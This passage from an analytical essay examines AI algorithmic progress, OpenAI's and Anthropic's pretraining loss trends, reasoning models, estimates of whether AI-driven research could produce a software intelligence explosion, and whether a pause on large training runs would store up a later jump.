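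According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the big AI companies put a lot of their compute into experiments that compare training recipes. This makes it less likely that a big improvement to current methods has gone untested. It is much weaker evidence against a big improvement from methods that no laboratory thinks are worth an experiment.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

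The estimate of sixfold growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from Ho and colleagues, who first had to put many different tests on one scale. A single test is useful for only a year or two, because weak models score near zero on it and strong ones soon score near 100%. They collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests and fitted the equation

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

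To separate better methods from bigger training runs, they assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithm. They estimated k from families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. With k fixed, any capability that compute cannot explain goes into b. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of

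e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which rests on three families of four models each.

| Model family | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

If extra compute adds little capability, as appears true of the LLaMA 3.1 models, better methods must account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues trust that family least but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which the comparison of LSTMs with Transformers makes doubtful.

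*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three lower estimates, which imply gains of about three- to fourfold a year. They may be lower partly because the best-known of them covers only pretraining, whereas test scores also reflect the work developers do on a model afterwards.

#### Catching up

An analysis posted on an online forum in December 2025 gives a much higher figure for a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls after a model first reaches it. The analyst averaged each model's scores on ten tests and set a threshold at every five points. For each threshold, the analyst drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold on an average weighted by the analyst's judgement.

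The trends for individual thresholds differ widely. The compute needed fell by a factor of two a year at one threshold and by a factor of 30,000 a year at the threshold just below it. A critic objected that models such as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3 inflated the result, because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, so the next comparable model was bound to look like a breakthrough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, matched Grok 3 about a week later, apparently with far less compute, though algorithms could not plausibly have improved that much in a week.

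When the analyst removed both models, the weighted average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim that those models were driving the result, but still had concerns about the method. By the end, their views were fairly close. The analyst expected the compute needed to match one Chinese model to fall 20-fold over the following year, and the critic expected it to fall about 13-fold.

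The compute needed to catch up probably falls a lot each year, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. This rate is better evidence of how quickly a discovery would spread to owners of smaller clusters, and it should not be read as the size of the discovery overhang. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on text written by a stronger one and already knows that the goal is reachable, while the first developer had neither advantage. Later models also reason for longer before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

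#### Runs below 10²⁶ operations

Kaplan makes the stronger claim that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities of Anthropic's own models over the past few years. Ho and colleagues estimate a more even split. Leading models gained 0.55 units each year, of which about 0.3 would have come even with training compute held fixed. Larger runs account for the rest, a bit under half. Both could be right, since Kaplan has internal data and the 0.3 estimate has a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units.

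Kaplan expects that a company could remain at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, and the scale of Anthropic's runs supports him. Many of the 2026 models that stayed below that threshold used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the count includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there replied that Anthropic had said only that "most" of its models stayed below the threshold, so the largest may well have used more.

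Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. If a rented chip costs $3 an hour and does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, both rough figures, that money would buy about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for some fifty such runs of 10²⁶ operations. The final training run is therefore a small part of the bill, but Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

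If overhang means how far a developer could quickly scale up a training run, Anthropic has a sizeable one. It could try a run ten times as large by diverting about a fifth of half a year's compute. With k at 0.168, that would add about 0.39 capability units, or roughly eight months of recent progress. This would be a useful gain but not a sudden jump, and the experiments it displaced might have yielded as much.

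A large training run also does not guarantee a better model. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

### OpenAI's loss curve in 2026

The most dramatic recent sign of acceleration is OpenAI's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. The paper argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI.

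*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Loss is the average negative logarithm of such probabilities for every word, or piece of a word, in a test text. A loss of 0.99, which is roughly GPT-3.5's figure according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), means the model typically gave the correct word or piece a probability of about 37%. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest released model in the series, has a loss of 0.761, or 47%. The test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models had not trained on.

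In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, excluding an unreleased internal one. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

At the new rate, the fall over nine months is about 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. By November 2026, OpenAI was therefore about 4.6 years ahead of its earlier trend. AI Impacts requires a lead of ten years for even a moderate discontinuity, which OpenAI would reach in about October 2027 if the new rate continued. The gain was also spread over several models rather than coming from one.

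The answer changes a lot if the trend is fitted to records, as AI Impacts' is, instead of to all the models. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, had a loss of 0.876. The record fell by 0.114 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and by 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to Astra. If we date GPT-3.5 to March 2022, the first fall took 35 months and the second took 21, so progress was about 1.7 times as fast over the second period. On that trend, Astra is only a little over a year ahead of schedule.

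Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years apart. A trend drawn from those two models, ignoring GPT-4.5, is almost flat, so any improvement appears centuries ahead of it. The record-low losses seem a better basis for judging a jump, because they include what OpenAI could already do when it spent enough. But they mix expensive models with cheap ones, which is why Raschka wanted to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall in loss came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

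A straight line may also be the wrong shape for an earlier trend, because loss gets harder to reduce as it approaches its floor. Suppose, using invented values, that the floor is 0.5 and the loss above it is inversely proportional to compute to the power of 0.15. With unchanged methods, going from GPT-3.5's loss to GPT-4.5's would take about six times as much compute, and going from there to Astra's would take about eleven times as much. The second fall in loss would then represent more progress than the first, even though they are the same size.

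#### Why the curve bent

The simplest explanation involves an overhang. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks the company then had a backlog of both chips and ideas, and used them in a few progressively larger runs over five or six months. gw offers this as a hypothesis that other explanations must improve on, not as established fact, and criticised METR for leaving it out.

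This is plausible, and it resembles what happened in American factories after the First World War, when delayed growth arrived within a decade. It also mildly supports the overhang argument, because a stock of unused ideas and hardware did produce faster progress once somebody fixed the obstacle. However, the gains took most of a year to arrive and came through several intermediate models. In his own post, Pachocki seems to give more credit to methods. According to overfeed.news, he describes an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining and says that a similar one could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

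Some of the bend could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for a change in how OpenAI cuts text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new pieces were longer, each would be harder to guess, and GPT-4o would score worse than it should. That would hide real progress in 2024 and make later progress look more sudden. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. The test also consists of code, so a model trained on a larger share of code would improve more on the test than on other tasks.

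Anthropic's losses are a partial check. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures from the charts in Kaplan's article. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Anthropic's best released model is now at 0.237, and an unreleased one from November 2026 is at 0.225. The company measures loss differently from OpenAI, so only the rates of decline are comparable. Anthropic's loss has fallen about 1.4 times as fast since early 2025 as before, or 1.7 times counting the unreleased model. The acceleration is real but far short of sevenfold, and it is close to what OpenAI's records show.

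Capabilities did not speed up sevenfold either. The Chinese report says METR found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies Ho and colleagues' method to current models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR researchers suggested a reason: models differ in how well they use additional output, so a model with a weaker base may make up the difference by writing more before it answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its usual research.

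### Reasoning models: more from the same base

OpenAI's first reasoning (or "thinking") models were o1 and o3. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning. Kaplan uses o1 and o3 to show what pretraining loss does not measure. The table adds scores from Ho and colleagues, which support the same conclusion.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of ECI | Ho and colleagues' capability score |
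|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four models and the other three are level, but o1 and o3 are well ahead of both GPT models in capability. The two capability scales agree closely, but they are not independent because they use overlapping tests. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

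The gain is big when expressed as compute. With k at 0.168, the step from GPT-4o to o1 was worth

e^((2.28 − 1.77) / 0.168) ≈ 21

so OpenAI would have needed a training run about 21 times as large to get the same improvement from the old recipe. For o3 the factor is about 82. Using the LLaMA 2 value of k gives 13 and 40, and the LLaMA 3.1 value gives 70 and nearly 480. Part of the gain comes from the extra compute that o1 and o3 use on every answer, so it was not free.

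Reasoning models are probably the clearest case of a discovery overhang in recent AI. GPT-4 had nearly the same loss as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and came out about a year and a half earlier, in March 2023. If the losses are comparable, a good enough base model existed all that time, and mainly the later training was missing. Cost was presumably also an obstacle, because reinforcement learning needs the model to make very many attempts at each task, and GPT-4 was expensive to run.

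Before 2024, the best models gained 0.352 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale. At that rate, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 would have taken about 1.4 years, but it took seven months. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken 2.1 years, but it took eleven months. Both models put OpenAI about a year ahead of the earlier trend. o1's lead over the best model already available was smaller, about nine months, because Anthropic had released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. These leads are remarkable for a change in training, but they are about a tenth of AI Impacts' threshold for a jump.

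The larger effect was on the speed of later progress. Ho and colleagues found that leading models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. But when they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and the break they found came some months before the first reasoning model. Other measures also show faster progress. Epoch AI estimates a 90% acceleration in ECI and, from October 2024, a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, the length of task that models can complete.

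Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend shapes by how well each predicted later models from earlier ones. On three of four measures, the best was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets only five tries, showed no acceleration. It included only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected. Still, the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

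OpenAI also needed time to get the most out of the new training techniques. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI applied the techniques to a smaller model. The techniques were probably not mature enough to use at GPT-4.5's scale. This fits the view that people use a new method badly at first and get most of its benefit over the following years.

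Other laboratories benefited from reinforcement learning for reasoning even later. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), broke ECI down by company and found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company accelerated once, when it got the method to work at scale, and Anthropic took about a year longer than OpenAI even though the method was public. The more common explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that AI coding agents have begun to speed up its research.

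## AI research done by AI on a fixed stock of chips

If AI coding agents are speeding up AI research, existing chips could yield far more capability without any single large discovery. Suppose an AI system finds a method that lets each copy of it run on 10% less compute. The same chips can then run about 11% more copies, all looking for the next improvement, so small gains can build on each other. A software intelligence explosion occurs when this process keeps accelerating AI progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

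AI research done by AI is the strongest current argument for fast catch-up on existing hardware, because it does not require the missing algorithm to arrive in one large step. It would also create a feedback loop like the one in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor analogy. But that loop can die out, as a reactor's chain reaction does when each fission causes fewer than one more on average.

### Doublings that get shorter or longer

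Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how fast improvements get harder to find. Economists measure this with a number called r, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. (It is unrelated to the r that stood for one copy's compute in the earlier count of copies.)

Let S be algorithmic efficiency and Q the total research done so far. By the definition of r, S is proportional to Q^r, so Q is proportional to S^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time S doubles, the chips can run twice as many copies, so research goes twice as fast. The next doubling then takes

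2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last one, and the growth rate changes by the inverse, 2^(1 − 1/r).

If r is 2, the next doubling of efficiency needs 1.41 times as much research from twice the workforce, so it takes 0.71 times as long. Each later doubling is shorter by the same factor, so infinitely many doublings would take 1 / (1 − 0.71), or about 3.4, times as long as the first. If efficiency is growing sixfold a year at the start, the first doubling takes 4.6 months, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after 16 months. In practice, some limit would stop this first. If r is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much research from twice the workforce, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress keeps slowing. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant.

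This assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If they duplicate one another's work, the threshold stays at r = 1 but the acceleration is gentler. For example, if twice as many researchers make research only 1.41 times as fast and r is 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take 6.3 times as long as the first.

### Estimates of r

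Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates for computer chess (Ege Erdil and colleagues), image recognition (Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden), and both image recognition and language models (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill), and adds one for current AI models. The last column below shows how long a thousandfold gain would take under each estimate if efficiency starts out growing sixfold a year.

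| Field and source | r | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 | 8.0 years |
| Current AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 | 3.2 years |
| Image recognition (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 | 2.4 years |
| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 | 2.2 years |
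| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 | 1.3 years |

At a constant sixfold improvement a year, the same gain takes 3.9 years. Even under the highest estimate, AI gets only about 2.6 years ahead of its old trend, so AI Impacts would not call the jump a discontinuity. But a laboratory that needs six months to test each system would have time for two rounds of tests during that gain instead of seven.

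All but one of the ranges include 1, so the data do not settle whether the loop would speed up. The answer also depends on what the researcher counts. For efficiency, Tadepalli uses mainly the compute needed to run a model to a fixed score, since that determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. It has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and

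r = ln(2.51) / ln(2.36) ≈ 1.07

Using the sixfold figure for training efficiency in the numerator would raise r to about 2.1. Counting the compute spent on experiments, which has grown about threefold a year, as research effort would lower r to about 0.84. Both choices are defensible, and they put r on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Work that still needs people

The derivation of r assumed that AI does all the research, which is not yet true. Tadepalli's model therefore requires AI both to become more efficient at the tasks it can do and to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. If AI only takes over more tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover more work, and the workforce does not grow.

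Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks. The lengths of METR's 96 test tasks imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Comparing that with the growth in staff gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. Efficiency is the tighter constraint, at 1.07. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs.

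Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The estimate for human tasks looks less reliable than a reader might assume from the figure of 3.45, because it assumes that a task's length measures how hard it is for AI. Choosing what to study next, for example, may take a good researcher an hour and still be the last thing that AI learns to do well.

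In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) approach the same question using observed gains in productivity. They take r to be about 1, since efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. A 2.7-fold rise in effective compute adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To sustain the pace of progress with no extra chips or people, those 6.5 points must make research 2.7 times as productive, or about 15% per point.

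Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, compounded. METR (2026) surveyed a broader group of technical workers in May, and the median response was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, which is only 2 to 4% per point.

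However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the return. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the latest return would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Experiments compete for the same chips

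AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. As an invented example, suppose research output is 2 / (1/K + 1/L), where K is compute for experiments and L is the number of researchers, and both start at 1. With K fixed, doubling the researchers raises output by a third, and ten times as many raise it by 82%. Even an infinite number would only double it, so in this example a fixed stock of chips stops the explosion whatever ideas the AI researchers have.

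In real research, though, more researchers might get by with less compute by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, investigated this using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much a company shifts between researchers and compute when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, researchers can largely replace compute and an intelligence explosion is possible. If it is below 1, an explosion would happen only if new ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

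The first model gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher, as one would expect if either can replace the other. The second model counted experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The elasticity in this model was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra large experiments.

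It is impossible to tell from the 27 data points which of the two models is correct. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The size of this ratio does not matter if it is constant, but changes in it could badly distort the second model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. The two figures may be based on different ways of classifying compute, but the gap between them shows that outsiders know little about the most important input.

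Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make a stronger assumption, that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they forecast that AI able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability will arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. This forecast is useful for planning around a chip shortage, but it is not evidence against a software explosion because, as they acknowledge, their assumption rules one out.

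AI systems that do research need chips to run on, as well as chips for their experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. When the stock of chips is fixed, chips that run agents can't be used for experiments, and Tadepalli's model leaves out this tradeoff.

The best reply to the compute objection is that AI may learn to get more from each experiment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some early evidence. The company picked 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had set off in an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to choose the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, judged whether the AI's choice or the researcher's was better. Claude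 Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. If better choices mean fewer wasted experiments, the same chips can support more useful research. However, Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so the test does not show that Claude has better judgement in general.

AI can also reduce the computing time that experiments need. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code must have been very slow, and a laboratory's own training code has much less waste to remove.

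Training time sets another limit, which adding researchers cannot remove. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a "reproduction number" to compare how much each improvement speeds up later research with how fast the research gets harder. When the number is above 1, gains amplify from one generation of models to the next, but even with unlimited researchers they multiply by at most that number per development cycle. If the number is 2 and a new model takes six months to develop, the extra gains can double no faster than every six months, so the ever-shorter doublings in the derivation cannot happen. Better ways of running an existing model avoid this limit because a laboratory can install them in days.

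### Gains that depended on bigger runs

Scale-dependent methods, which help more in larger training runs, raise a different problem. Past estimates of efficiency growth come from years when training runs were getting much larger. With frozen compute, the same discoveries would have improved efficiency less, so the numerator of r is too high.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains the correction with invented numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the 2026 methods look 3.3 times as efficient. To find the gain at fixed compute, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods on 10²⁵ operations and estimate how many operations the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5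 × 10²⁵, the gain is 2.5-fold.

Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because he guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, too short a time for their training runs to grow much. That seems right for figures from inside the companies. But the published estimates of r mostly come from outsiders comparing public models over several years, so they may need a larger correction. With the invented figures, r would fall by about a quarter, from 1.2 to 0.91. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 would fall below 1 after a correction of only 7%.

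Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining methods improve 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Dividing these rates by the growth in staff gives an r of 0.47 at small scale and 1.07 at the frontier. A real explosion would take place at today's very large scale, so 0.47 is too pessimistic, but the difference between the two values shows how much the choice of scale matters.

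Davidson's correction also cannot measure the discoveries that bigger runs make possible. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model, in which better algorithms add capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. If compute stops growing, capability soon stops growing too, however clever the researchers are. They also give a good reason to doubt the model. Laboratories may have found methods that suit ever larger runs because they were building ever larger runs, and with a fixed stock of chips they would look for other methods. Nobody can test this with past data, because no leading laboratory has spent years improving its methods at a constant scale.

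### Has the loop begun?

The best outside evidence on the speed of AI research comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying estimate that Anthropic's version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

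Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and was 1.4 when other developers' models were included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses, with much less confidence, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was then getting reinforcement learning to work at scale. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate.

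In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They note that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, since staff are only one input to progress. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026. A miss of that size is a good reason to shorten the forecast, but also to be cautious about the model that produced the new one.

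A doubled pace does not show that r is above 1. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory below that threshold can make fast progress, and one above it can accelerate too slowly at first to notice. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Most of the dispute is about whether it does. One year of faster progress is not enough to tell whether the acceleration is sustaining itself or came from a single large improvement in researchers' tools.

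Other measurements of the speed-up are weaker. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Controlled trials would be better, but METR (2026) reported in February that its latest trial had become unreliable because many developers refused to work without AI. Their absence probably lowered the measured benefit, whereas people tend to overestimate their own speed-up.

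Anthropic argues that the loop does not need brilliant ideas. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Anthropic says Claude is already good at that work. This is plausible, but small improvements also run out. Gundlach and colleagues found that the refinements they tested on the Transformer together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

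AI has done less well at research that nobody has specified in advance. Trehan and Chopra (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, had AI attempt four research projects autonomously and found weaknesses both in how it carried out the work and in how it judged which ideas were worth pursuing. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals.

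Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found a similar gap in METR's own tests. Models are improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

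If AI can improve only some parts of the process, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to speed up and later stall. Suppose two steps each use half the compute in a training run, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of ten. The total falls to 55% of what it was, and no further work on that step can bring it below 50%. Doubling efficiency again would then require improving the other step, which AI cannot yet improve.

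## Would a pause in AI development store up a jump?

Governments could create an overhang by banning large training runs. If chipmakers carried on as usual, better and cheaper chips would accumulate during the ban, and developers could use them all at once when it ended. Many opponents of a pause argue that it would replace steady progress with a sudden and more dangerous burst.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose thought chips would keep improving during any realistic pause. Chips are politically harder to restrict than AI software because they are also used in consumer electronics and scientific computers, and most pause proposals at the time left chip research alone. Belrose expected the amount of compute a dollar buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. A dollar would then buy 16 times as much compute after ten years and 256 times as much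 after twenty.

Belrose expected "a rapid and fairly discontinuous increase in AI capabilities" if the pause ended all at once. She attributed almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to sudden advances. When each system is only a little more capable than the last, people can use the older, well-tested ones to help align the new one, but a sudden advance removes that help.

Those factors look smaller next to recent algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a 16-fold gain from better chips equals about a year and a half of algorithmic progress, and the 256-fold gain over a twenty-year pause equals about three years. Belrose's figures leave out growth in spending on chips, which has contributed more than better chips in recent years and which a pause might reduce.

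### Could laboratories catch up?

In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman considered a cap on the size of training runs, the kind of policy most likely to create an overhang. He argued that a cap leads to a later burst of progress only if it ends suddenly or laboratories evade it, and only if the laboratories can then get back to roughly where they would have been without it.

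At one extreme, the best AI that anyone could build improves every year whatever laboratories do, and they reach that level as soon as the law allows. At the other, they resume at the old speed from where they stopped, so a two-year cap delays everything by two years. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but says he does not know where.

He does give a reason to lean towards the second extreme, which is that AI progress leads to further progress. A laboratory learns from each large run, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if it had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, produce useful data and speed up research. A cap would weaken all of these effects. The effect on research speed has become much more important since 2023, if METR is right that AI now accounts for most of the speed-up in Anthropic's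 progress. Laboratories under a cap could still use their existing models for research, though, so they would lose only the extra help from better ones.

OpenAI's recent history may be the closest thing to a test of whether a pause would store up a jump. If gw is right about the company's backlog of chips and ideas, OpenAI took five or six months to work through it, which is faster than the old rate but far from overnight. OpenAI also kept its staff, customers and research going throughout, which makes this a favourable case for catching up quickly.

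#### How a cap might end

A cap could expire on a fixed date or when a specified condition is met. Courts could strike it down, or a government could lift it after an impressive achievement by a foreign rival, which Stein-Perlman calls a Sputnik moment. He thinks a sudden end is plausible but far from inevitable, and suggests planning what follows a cap before imposing it, such as a gradual increase in the limit.

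Laboratories could also get round a cap while it is still in force. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several data centres with about 5,000 chips each might carry out one large training run between them. Inspectors might therefore have to watch quite small sites. Better algorithms also weaken a cap, because they reduce the compute a dangerous model needs until it fits under the limit.

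Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that this requirement shrinks by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a government sets its cap at a tenth of the compute that a dangerous model needs today. That margin would last about two years if the requirement shrank threefold a year, 15 months at sixfold and under seven months at sixtyfold. The top figure measures how fast developers catch up with stronger models that already exist, so the lower rates are a better guide to how long a cap would work if everyone obeyed it. Even so, Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research as well to hold AI back for more than a few months.

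If only some countries paused, developers elsewhere would keep improving the best systems. When the pause ended, the countries that had stopped would catch up quickly, but there would be no jump in what the world's best AI could do. Belrose assumed a partial pause of this kind and objected to it on other grounds, including that careless researchers would move abroad.

### Technologies that stopped and started again

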